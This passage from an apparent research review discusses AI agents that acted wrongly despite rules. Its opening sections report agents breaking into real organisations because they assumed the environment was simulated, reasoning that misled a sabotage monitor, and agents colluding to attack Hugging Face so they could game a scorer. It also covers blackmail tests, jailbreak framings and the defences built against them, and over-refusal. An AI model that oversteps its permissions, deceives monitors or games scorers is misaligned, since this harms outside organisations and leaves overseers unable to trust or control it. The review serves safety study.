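Opus 4.7 lacked a different premise, that it had no permission to act. In replays, it acted against the real company 69 per cent of the time, and a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and an instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. When asked, the model usually said it was authorised, but when asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted. Like Vrinda at the party, it could correct itself once someone else raised the matter.

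The internal research model's decision to stop was partly luck, since it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point. It always backed off when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never did when they started it with a statement that the internet was simulated. The target was the same each time, so this is good evidence that the particular premise can decide what an agent does. The replays also suggest that the model needed the premise stated in its own reasoning, because it usually carried on after only seeing evidence that the situation was real.

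It is less clear whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed its targets were simulated. When told that its operators would not read the answer, it admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. The researchers also used a tool that translates a model's internal states into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tool produced descriptions suggesting that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions.

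Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor, another model designed to catch sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it could not. All these results come from Anthropic's study of its own models, and other models did much of the grading. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

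### Why a model expects a simulation

Developers train agents largely on imitation websites, practice machines and other simulated environments. An agent that assumes it is in a simulation during training is nearly always right, and its mistakes there hurt no one. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, it excused reckless or dishonest acts because the environment was simulated. In one case, it paid with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox (an isolated test environment).

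Anthropic suggests that this kind of training may bias its models towards expecting a simulation whenever they are uncertain. It did not find a definite cause. Such excuses became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, which is evidence against the idea that training consistently rewarded them.

Security exercises strengthen the expectation because their designers deliberately include realistic details. A realistic target is therefore weak evidence that a system is real. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in July and found only six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems.

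In these incidents, the model's belief that it was in a test gave it a reason to behave worse, whereas researchers often worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test than it would in ordinary use. New tests are therefore hard to interpret. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The results do not establish how often they would judge a real system to be simulated.

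### A ten per cent chance of a real target

An agent can weigh the evidence correctly and still act wrongly. Suppose one exercise in 10,000 is connected to real systems by mistake, and an agent finds evidence that is 1,000 times as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one. The odds that its target is real rise from about 1:10,000 to about 1:10. The agent should be about 90 per cent sure that the target is simulated, but if it attacks, it accepts a roughly 10 per cent chance of attacking a real organisation.

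Whether that chance is acceptable depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the target is real, *B* the benefit of completing the exercise if it is simulated, and *H* the harm of the attack if it is real. Attacking has a better expected result than stopping only if:

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*

When *p* is 0.1, *H* must be less than nine times *B* for the agent to continue. One more completed exercise is worth little, while a break-in can expose many people's data, so the agent should stop even though it is probably in a simulation.

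It could also ask its operators. Asking is better than attacking whenever it would settle the matter and its downside, *C*, is less than *pH*. But in the Claude incidents, the evaluators also thought there was no internet access, so asking would have helped only if it had made them check the connection.

In one replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When asked why it was proceeding, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. It also argued that its next step, registering an account, was not itself harmful. Even at 1 per cent, proceeding would be justified only if the harm of the planned attack were less than 99 times the benefit. Across many such conversations in which Mythos 5 had admitted that harm was possible, it went back to claiming certainty 56 per cent of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7 per cent of the time.

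This complicates the comparison with Aristotle, whose examples of the particular premise, such as "this is sweet", do not allow for probability. If the rule is "do not attack real organisations", an agent needs the premise "this is real" before the rule applies, and any doubt seems to permit the attack. The rule "do not attack what may well be real" requires only the premise "this may well be real". In many replays, Mythos 5 said that the situation might well be real and went ahead anyway, so under the second rule it did not fail for lack of a particular premise.

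Anthropic now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The latter is a particular premise that may be false, and a model that then finds itself online may conclude that the internet is fake. The recommended wording is a rule that applies whether or not the model has access. A model can still stop following a rule, however. In replays, a reminder to stay within the task made Mythos 5 stop 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier.

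### Agents that recognised the attack and joined it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had much less doubt about what they were doing. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks that each require an agent to exploit a specified software flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

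METR found that the agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers. So they already had the kind of premise that Mythos 5 explained away and Opus 4.7 hardly considered. Telling them that Hugging Face was real, or that they lacked permission, would probably have made little difference.

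This looks more like a rival rule, or like Charles's view that a person can put both premises together and still fail to act. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate whether this caused the behaviour. A tendency to cheat may also have contributed. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack, and none of the released Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38 per cent of runs.

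The evidence about the agents' reasoning has weaknesses. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though instances of that model took part in the attack. METR warns that the analysis may be too charitable to the agents. An agent may also write that an attack is unethical without using that judgement when it decides what to do. Replaying the transcripts with altered evidence could test this, but about 95 per cent of the agents were instances of an internal OpenAI model that the company has since deactivated and withdrawn from research use.

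## Training models to answer the same request in the same way

If a model refuses a plain request but grants the same request inside a story, its refusal shows how it should have answered the second time. In *consistency training*, developers therefore train the model to respond to the framed request as it responds to the plain one. They don't give it a new rule or teach it to reason about which policy a request would break, which was the method used to repair s1.1. This leaves the universal premise alone and changes how the model handles the case. It is less clear whether the training corrects the particular premise or only the answer.

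### The plain answer as the target

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions of the idea on Google's Gemma and Gemini models. They wrapped harmful requests from a public collection in several kinds of jailbreak, including role-play. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

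In the output version, the original model first answers the plain request, *x*, and its refusal, *y*, becomes the target. The researchers then adjust the model's parameters to make that refusal more likely after the framed request, *x̃*. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, adds up over the tokens of the refusal:

L = −Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x̃*, *y* up to *t*)

If the model gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 0.1 after the request for a story, that word adds 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the word adds only 0.1. In the fraud example, the model would learn to answer the request for a story with the same refusal it gave to the request for the message.

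Irpan and colleagues measured harmful answers on two sets of jailbreaks, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. They measured over-refusal with harmless requests that look harmful, from XSTest and WildJailbreak. The table gives percentages for two of the five models and includes the activation version, which the next part explains.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers, ClearHarm | Harmful answers, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
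|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Output | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Activation | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Output | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Activation | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |

The output version made both models much harder to jailbreak, but Gemini then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. These requests are written in the style of jailbreaks, which suggests that Gemini had partly learned to refuse the style. Every training example ended in a refusal, so a model could reduce its loss by refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak, even a harmless request.

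Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with helpful answers would solve this problem, but they did not test it. Consistency training could itself supply such examples. For example, the model's answer to a plain request for a genuine bank letter could be the target for the same request inside a story. The model would then have to base its answer on the request, because the story alone would no longer predict the right answer.

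The framed prompts may also matter more than which model supplies the refusals. When the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, harmful answers on ClearHarm fell to 11.2 per cent, and the model still answered 87.5 per cent of the WildJailbreak requests. Using the model's own answers still has a practical advantage, because the targets change when a developer retrains the model to follow a new policy.

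### Matching the model's hidden states

The activation version is meant to make the model process the framed request as it would the plain one. To test whether this could work, Irpan and colleagues first replaced hidden states directly. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, a standard test of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). The small model Gemma 2 2B resisted the suggestion 49 per cent of the time. This rose to 86 per cent when the researchers replaced its hidden states for the whole prompt with those from the same question without the suggestion.

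They then trained models to produce such states themselves. For each token that the two prompts share at the end, and at each layer, they took the hidden state from the framed prompt, *h*(*x̃*), and the original model's hidden state from the plain prompt, *h*₀(*x*). The loss is the average squared distance between them:

L = average of ‖*h*(*x̃*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

The target stays fixed, so training can only move the framed state towards the plain one. Matching states throughout the prompt made training unstable, so the researchers matched them only over the longest stretch of identical text at the end.

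The position of the frame therefore determines which step of the syllogism this training affects. If the story comes first and the request follows word for word, the shared text includes the request. Training then pushes the model to read the request as it would without the story. None of the other methods comes closer to correcting the particular premise. If the prompt ends with instructions about the story, or the story rewords the request, the prompts may share only the final formatting markers. Zhao and colleagues found mainly the refusal signal there, so training would mostly affect the step from premises to answer.

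The activation version worked about as well as the output version against sycophancy but usually much less well against jailbreaks. It reduced harmful answers on ClearHarm from 71.3 to 13.5 per cent in Gemma 2 27B, but had a much smaller effect in the newer Gemma 3 27B. Chowdhury and colleagues found that models still separated harmful from benign requests while reading them inside a frame, but lost most of the difference just before answering. This may partly explain the weaker results against jailbreaks, because a loss averaged over every shared token might act mostly on the tokens that needed the least correction.

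The two versions also changed the models differently. During sycophancy training in Gemma 3 4B, the output version moved the hidden states for the two prompts further apart, even as the answers became more alike. The model was learning to answer the framed prompt as it would the plain one, without representing the two prompts more similarly. This is evidence against the idea that the output version works by removing the frame's effect on classification. However, the distance reflects every feature in the hidden state, so harm recognition might have improved while other features diverged.

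The difference sometimes showed in the answers. When the Gemini models were asked for drug-making instructions while playing a boastful know-all, the one with output training refused as an AI assistant. The one with activation training stayed in character and talked about the legal and medical dangers instead, so it could refuse the harmful request without rejecting the role.

### Correcting the answers a model gives

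The output version trains a model on refusals that it did not produce in response to the frame. In *on-policy* training, the model learns from its own current answers. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, used two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed and sees the plain request. The other, the student, sees the framed request and writes an answer. The teacher then calculates how likely each token of that answer would have been after the plain request. For each token, the difference is:

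δₜ = log p_student(*y*ₜ | *x̃*, *y* up to *t*) − log p_teacher(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y* up to *t*)

Suppose the student begins its answer with "Sure". It gives that word a probability of 0.8 inside the frame, while the teacher gives it 0.02 after the plain request. The difference in log probability is ln(0.8/0.02), or about 3.7, so training makes "Sure" less likely. If the student instead begins with "Sorry", to which it gives a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives 0.9, the difference is about −2.2, and training makes "Sorry" more likely. Because the student keeps producing new answers during training, the corrections apply to the mistakes it currently makes.

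With reasoning models, the training also corrects the reasoning that excuses the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks how a character in a novel would make and sell counterfeit goods, and the student writes in its reasoning that this seems fine because it is fiction. The teacher is given only a request for a tutorial on counterfeiting, so it should assign that sentence a low probability. In the output version, the target for this example includes reasoning that describes the request as help with selling counterfeits. Both methods can therefore train a model to write the correct particular premise before it answers. It is uncertain whether the answer then depends on the written premise, since Ri and colleagues found that models often lean towards an answer before they start to reason.

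Han and colleagues trained three small open models on 100 harmful requests framed as role-play or scenarios, then tested them on 100 other requests with the same type of framing. Both versions of the training reduced the rate of harmful answers from 32–38 per cent to 4 per cent or less. In a harder test, the researchers trained another model to attack each defended model. The attacker had eight sessions for each request and could revise its prompt up to four times per session, using the target's replies. The table gives the percentage of 83 requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

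| Model | No consistency training | Output version | On-policy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The on-policy version did better on the Qwen models, but it is hard to say by how much because the paper's text and table disagree. The text gives 12 and 4 per cent for the output version on those models, while the table gives 16.9 and 12.0. The output version's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b also means little, because the same training reduced the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 90.6 to 6.8 per cent, and a model that can barely answer questions is hard to jailbreak.

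Irpan and colleagues trained on their examples once, whereas Han and colleagues trained on a much smaller set five to nine times for the output version, which may have caused part of the damage. On-policy training did less harm to gpt-oss-20b, which still scored 88.4 per cent in mathematics. But it caused more than minimal degradation in Qwen3-8B, which fell from 80.8 to 59.2 per cent in mathematics and from 57.1 to 37.9 per cent on difficult science questions.

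In one of the study's examples, which resembles the fraud story, a user asks for a film scene in which a scammer tries to deceive a victim. Qwen3-8B wrote the scene after output training but refused after on-policy training, much as it would refuse a plain request for a phishing script. The study counts the refusal as correct, although a real screenwriter might send the same request. The next section considers when such a context should change the answer.

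### Where in the model to require consistency

A frame could also affect a model by drawing its attention away from the request. When a model processes a token, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, and takes in more information from those with higher weights. If the heads give much of this weight to the story while the model processes the request, the model may interpret the request as part of the story.

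In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models to distribute this weight as they would without the frame. For each head and each shared token, their loss compares the distributions with and without the frame using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. They also introduced a method that matches activity inside the model's MLP blocks, which process each token's state separately after attention has brought in information from other tokens. They compared both methods with the output and activation versions.

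The attention method reduced jailbreaks most on average across five open models, although its lead over the activation version was within the margin of error. Irpan and colleagues had found the output version far better than the activation version at this task. The ranking evidently depends on the models, the data or the details of training, but nobody has established which.

The choice of target also mattered when an attacker wrote the first words of the model's answer, which can often make the model continue with harmful help. In tests by Gautam and colleagues, output training eliminated the effect of such openings, while the three internal methods did not work. Those methods match internal states over text that two prompts share, but this failure arises in the answer, after the model has read the request.

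Gautam and colleagues also examined how the four methods changed Gemma 3 4B, using questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The three internal methods moved the hidden states in similar directions. Output training moved them in a different direction, as Irpan and colleagues also saw. But when Gautam and colleagues blocked the change at any one of the middle layers, all four methods lost nearly all their benefit. So output training alters information that the model carries through its middle layers, rather than only making certain words likelier at the last moment.

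That still leaves open whether the information concerns harm. Researchers could find out by measuring Chowdhury and colleagues' two scores, harmfulness retention and refusal transfer, before and after each kind of training. If only refusal transfer rose, the training would have strengthened the link from recognition to refusal. If retention rose as well, the training would have changed how the model interpreted the request.

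### Raising harm recognition and refusal together

The training method in *HARC* (short for "harmfulness and refusal coupling") works directly on the signals for harm recognition and refusal. Chua and colleagues reasoned that if the two signals always rose together on harmful requests, a frame could no longer suppress one and leave the other intact. The method needs only harmful and harmless requests, not pairs of plain and framed prompts.

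For each harmful request, they measure the cosine similarity between the model's hidden state and the harmfulness direction at the end of the request, *p*_harm. They do the same for the refusal direction just before the answer, *p*_ref. Both should reach a chosen margin, *m*, and the loss penalises any shortfall:

L = max(0, *m* − *p*_harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*_ref)

This is called a hinge loss because it falls in a straight line until the signal reaches the margin, then stays at zero. Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is 0.5. If a role-play prompt leaves harm recognition at 0.6 but lowers refusal to −0.1, the first term is 0 because 0.6 exceeds the margin, and the second is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Training therefore raises only the refusal signal. If a reworded request has harm recognition at −0.2 and refusal at 0.3, the loss is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and most of it comes from harm recognition.

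For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive value of either signal. The researchers apply the same losses to the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to those of the original model.

The hinge loss has two independent terms, each of which pushes up its own signal, so it doesn't link the signals even though the method is called coupling. A loss that only strengthened the step from recognition to refusal would not help with the reworded request unless the model recognised the harm. *HARC* trains the particular premise and the conclusion at the same time, so we can't tell from its success which of them had been missing.

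The percentages of harmful answers on a public set of requests were:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after | Qwen 2.5 7B before | Qwen 2.5 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting | 47.0 | 6.0 | 74.8 | 14.0 |
| Persuasion | 65.5 | 1.0 | 72.8 | 4.0 |
| Nested fictional scenes | 24.5 | 1.0 | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| Disguise as code | 35.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| Average | 43.0 | 9.2 | 63.2 | 13.3 |

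The average attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. Inside the models, persona prompts and rewritten requests moved into the region that plain harmful requests occupy, with both signals active. Requests disguised as code stayed among the harmless ones. Chua and colleagues explain that the method amplifies a signal the model already has, and the requests disguised as code produced almost no signal. In Aristotle's example of the heavy water, this would be like training someone to put the glass down faster when he still cannot tell that the water is heavy.

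Refusals of harmless XSTest requests fell from 10.9 to 3.5 per cent in Llama and from 9.1 to 2.6 per cent in Qwen. Ordinary training on the same data produced more harmful answers than the coupling method and raised these refusals to 23.9 and 33.9 per cent. However, ordinary training also lacked the term that preserves harmless answers, which may account for much of the difference. XSTest consists mainly of plain questions that look dangerous, so it does not show how the models would treat a novelist.

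The researchers added the losses on the answer to catch requests that a model recognises too late. But training on the request alone, or on the answer alone, reduced successful attacks about as much as training on both. The main benefit of using both was that the models refused fewer harmless requests. Anyone who can retrain the model can also easily remove the protection, since about 160 harmful examples were enough to break it.

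### A role that makes a model more careful

A frame can also make a model safer. Most of the models Qin and colleagues studied gave fewer harmful answers when playing heroes than when playing no character. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) used roles as a safeguard without any training. They gave the model a standing instruction that it was a helpful assistant but also, privately, a mother and a school principal, and that it would not give answers that went against the values of those roles. The same model then reviewed its answer in each role and suggested changes, for up to two rounds.

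On harmful requests from WildJailbreak, unsafe outputs from DeepSeek-V3 fell from 81.4 to 3.6 per cent, mostly because of the review. The instruction alone reduced them only to 59.0 per cent, while a list of safety principles reduced them to 53.2 per cent. With review, the principles reached 32.0 per cent, far worse than the 3.6 per cent reached with the roles. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, most of the improvement came from the instruction, which alone cut unsafe outputs from 57.9 to 20.0 per cent. The review reduced them further to 9.8 per cent.

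The review may work because it gives the model a second chance to supply the particular premise, this time while reading a finished answer instead of continuing the story. Chua and colleagues observed that models can recognize harm late, and a review would let them act on that recognition before the user sees the text. This explanation is speculative because the study did not examine the models' internals.

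Zhou and colleagues argue that a role brings both values and a way of interpreting situations, whereas a list of principles supplies only the values. "Mother" worked better than the more abstract "parent", and they take this as evidence that a concrete role helps a model identify which values a case involves. This is close to Tanaka's view that what people notice depends on their character. But the instruction also forbids answers that conflict with the role, so it adds a universal premise in addition to whatever effect it has on the particular one.

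The method also affected what agents did. In a test where an AI agent can blackmail someone, GPT-4.1 did so in 65 per cent of runs when the secret was an affair, but giving it the role of principal reduced the rate to 11 per cent. In a version about bribery, the two roles together reduced the rate from 36 to 8 per cent. An agent can consider blackmail without misreading the situation, so the role probably helped here by adding to the reasons against blackmail.

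The likely drawback is over-refusal, which the main experiments did not measure. Tests of Qwen3-8B's general abilities showed almost no change, but they included no harmless requests that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. The roles that worked best were guardians of children, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that content safe for children is generally safe. That standard would exclude a good deal of crime fiction. In one of their examples, the model refused to explain how someone might discredit dissenting voices, though a journalist could have good reason to ask.

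### Familiar wrappers and unseen frames

A model that has only learned to recognize certain frames will fail when an attacker invents a new one. Tests on frames that were not in the training data are therefore the best evidence of what a method has taught the model, but few of the studies report those results separately.

Irpan and colleagues reported one combined figure for a mixture of old and new jailbreaks. Han and colleagues tested on requests held out of training, but did not hold out any kinds of frame. Their second test was more demanding because the attacking model could invent its own frames, but it started from examples of the same role-play and scenario prompts that the defended models had trained on. *HARC* offers stronger evidence because it worked against persuasion, rewriting and nested fiction without training on pairs of plain and framed requests. Nobody has yet tested it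 against an attacker who knows how it works.

Gautam and colleagues ran the clearest test of new frames. A prompt can give a model a series of harmless biographical facts that together suggest a particular person, and the model may then answer as that person. The researchers trained Gemma 3 27B to resist this using facts about Hitler, then tested it on 44 personas, 43 of them new. After output training, the model no longer adopted any of the identities, and it still answered well under benign personas. But none of the methods they tested protected the model when the facts came after the question, which suggests that what it learned was tied to the form of the attack.

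Training a model against one failure did not reliably protect it against others either. Training it to resist a user's wrong suggestions barely changed how often it gave harmful answers to ClearHarm jailbreaks, from 49 per cent to 47. Training it to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers raised that rate to 87 per cent. Gautam and colleagues think the model had learned to remain engaged under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. If consistency training taught models to ignore irrelevant context in general, both results should have been better.

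Even training on jailbreaks failed in this comparison. The output version left the rate of harmful answers on ClearHarm at 51 per cent, although Irpan and colleagues had reduced it from 76.4 to 11.0 per cent in the same model. The output version did reduce sycophancy and the effect of forced openings. The two teams used different training set-ups, and possibly different jailbreaks at test time, but the large gap between their results is a reason not to rely on either figure alone.

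A better experiment would vary the frame and the request separately. Researchers could train a model on requests framed as fiction, then give it harmful and harmless requests in new stories and in an unfamiliar frame, such as hypotheticals. A model that had learned to refuse requests because they were in stories would refuse the harmless ones in fiction and grant the harmful ones in hypotheticals. If training had only strengthened the link from recognition to refusal, the model should refuse harmful requests in either frame when its harm signal was high and grant them when it was low. A model that had learned to classify requests correctly would have a high harm signal for harmful requests in both frames and would answer the harmless ones.

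## When the description should change the answer

Consistency training treats any difference between a model's answers to a plain request and a framed version of it as an error. But many users' circumstances change what the model would be doing by helping them, so for them a different answer isn't an error. A model that ignored every frame would resist some jailbreaks, but only by disregarding facts that matter.

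### How context changes an act

Suppose one novelist asks for a chapter in which a swindler wins a pensioner's trust, and another asks for a complete message that would persuade a real pensioner to hand over her savings. Both may be telling the truth about their books. The first novelist needs readers to believe in the swindler, and she can do that by showing his patience on the telephone, the pensioner's wish to be polite, and a line or two of what he writes. The second wants a message that would work outside the book, which few novels need. There is no sharp line between the two requests, because what persuades a reader overlaps with what persuades a victim. But a working fraud usually needs payment details and answers to the victim's likely doubts, which a chapter can leave out.

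In other cases, the two people want the same text. A nurse asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can take in a day and how much would be dangerous. A stranger who has spent the conversation describing his despair asks the same question. The same correct figures may help the nurse prevent an overdose and help the stranger take one. "Answering this request may help someone harm himself" is a reasonable particular premise in his case but not in hers, and only the context shows the difference.

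Frames work as jailbreaks partly because they imitate contexts that should change the answer. Training a model to ignore such contexts protects it against liars, but also makes it treat honest users as if they were lying.

### What excessive caution costs

The usual tests of over-refusal count how often a model refuses harmless requests. XSTest, which several of the training studies used, has 250 harmless questions, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and 200 dangerous ones that resemble them (Röttger et al., 2023). Some of the defences described earlier, including consistency training and training on safety reasoning, made certain models refuse many more harmless requests.

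Counting refusals does not detect a model that agrees to write a villain but writes him badly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested for this using characters from literary scenes. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro label each character's traits and moral level, then chose 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. They gave eighteen models a character's profile, the scene, and an instruction to play the part as an expert actor.

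Other language models rated the results. They listed each point where the writing did not fit the character's traits and gave it a severity from 1 to 5. The score was:

S = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

Here *D* is the sum of the severities, *D*ₘ is the highest single severity, and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances for inconsistency in a longer dialogue. A character who speaks four times and has one inconsistency of severity 4 scores 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.6, or 3.2, which is about the average for the most virtuous characters.

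| Characters | Share of the full collection (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 23.6 | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3 | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 27.5 | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.6 | 2.62 |

The gap between paragons and villains is 0.59, slightly more than the penalty for one extra inconsistency of the lowest severity. The effect is modest, but it appeared whether the prompt used "you are" or "you are playing", and letting models reason first did not remove it.

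Most of the drop in how well models play characters comes between flawed but good characters and egoists. Villains are rare in the collection, but egoists are more common than paragons, so a shortage of bad characters in the training data is unlikely to be the only reason models play them poorly.

Models had the most trouble with traits such as "manipulative" and "deceitful", and often replaced scheming with open aggression. In one scene, a fantasy queen tries to charm her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which she insulted her rival and he threatened violence. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than generic aggression.

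They infer this cause but did not test it, because they never compared the same model with and without safety training. As evidence, they cite Claude Opus 4.1, which ranked 16th of the 18 models at playing villains but second on a leaderboard of general conversational ability. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked even lower at playing villains, and they do not single out either model for strong safety training. Qwen3-Max's score also fell more between the second and third levels (0.65) than Claude Sonnet 4.5's did (0.48).

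If the explanation is right, models are cautious about the wrong thing. A queen who manipulates a rival in a fantasy story cannot harm anyone outside it. Yet several models in the study by Qin and colleagues usually gave harmful help when they played villains. The two studies mostly used different models, but together they suggest that safety training can make a character less convincing without stopping him from giving usable instructions.

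### What developers' published rules allow

OpenAI publishes its intended rules for its models in the Model Spec, and released the current version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written seven months earlier, distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. A user can override a default against abuse by asking the model to insult him for fun, but a hard rule applies if he asks for help making a bomb. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and writes that this hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged.

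A story can therefore change a model's tone, point of view and much of its subject matter, but it cannot remove a hard rule. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's February 2025 announcement of an earlier version, commits to users' freedom to explore and create but bans detailed instructions for building a bomb. OpenAI's hard rules also cover behaviour that would break the law, which should exclude a working fraud. But this is only the universal premise, and someone still has to decide whether a particular chapter contains a working fraud.

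OpenAI concedes that it rarely knows a user's full situation or intentions, what the user will do with the answer, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. Detailed policies are partly meant to make up for this by settling many judgement calls in advance, so that similar prompts get similar answers. When a model cannot check a user's claims, it should usually give the user the benefit of the doubt. For instance, it should help write a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification.

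The October version of the Model Spec adds a section called "consider context carefully". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as guidance on using conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the document's example of a user comparing job offers. The model may take into account that he once said he wanted predictable hours, provided it states this assumption and lets him correct it. That works because he has no reason to mislead the model about his hours, whereas a user who needs a false purpose to get dangerous help would not correct the assumption.

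For agents, the new version deals more directly with unreliable descriptions of the situation. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task is described as a simulation or looks like one. Under this rule, Claude Mythos 5's guess that the internet was simulated would not have justified publishing its malicious package. However, an operator who wrongly believes that a system is isolated could explicitly tell the model that side effects are not real. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects. When an agent attacks the wrong company, for example, the break-in is what it set out to do rather than a side effect.

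He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The novelist and the nurse are difficult cases. Writing a rule down also does not guarantee that models will follow it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the document.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic considers refusing to engage with fiction or hypotheticals a fault of over-cautious models. Anthropic says that if someone wants a realistic portrayal of a crime, Claude should weigh the value of the creative work against the chance that someone will use the information to do harm.

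When Claude cannot check a claim, Anthropic recommends that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. Claude should withhold some help because it is so dangerous that even one sender in a million misusing it would be too many, but other help is harmless or valuable enough to give even if most senders have bad intentions. Claude may be more forthcoming about maximum medication doses when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, but it should remember that people also claim such jobs when attempting jailbreaks.

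Anthropic also holds that a user who gets help by lying takes on part of the responsibility for what follows. Aristotle would agree that the deceived party deserves pardon. These views settle whom to blame, but they don't prevent harm such as the pensioner losing her savings.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

If a model can't tell why someone wants a text, it can at least consider what the text would contain. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's *safe-completion* training, which takes this approach. Earlier training taught models to classify the request and then either comply or refuse. In safe-completion training, graders score the answer for helpfulness and safety, and the reward is the product of the two scores.

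Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A complete scam message might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A chapter that shows how the swindler manipulates his victim, without including a message anyone could send, might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. Training would push the model towards the chapter, which is also what most novelists want.

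Yuan and colleagues compared models trained with safe completion to models trained to refuse. The safe-completion models were more helpful, and also safer on requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Their unsafe answers were also less severe. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.

Safe completion changes which particular premise the model needs. The model has to judge whether its answer contains a usable fraud, rather than whether the user is asking for help to commit one, which depends on the user's purpose. In the small models that Chowdhury and colleagues studied, the signal that distinguishes harmful from benign content mostly survived the jailbreak's redescription, so safe completion may rely on something that models retain. Safe completion also removes the advantage of opening with a refusal or a warning. When Fable 5.1 declined to encourage emotional abuse and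 then listed the tactics as things to recognise, a grader of the answer would have had to score the list itself.

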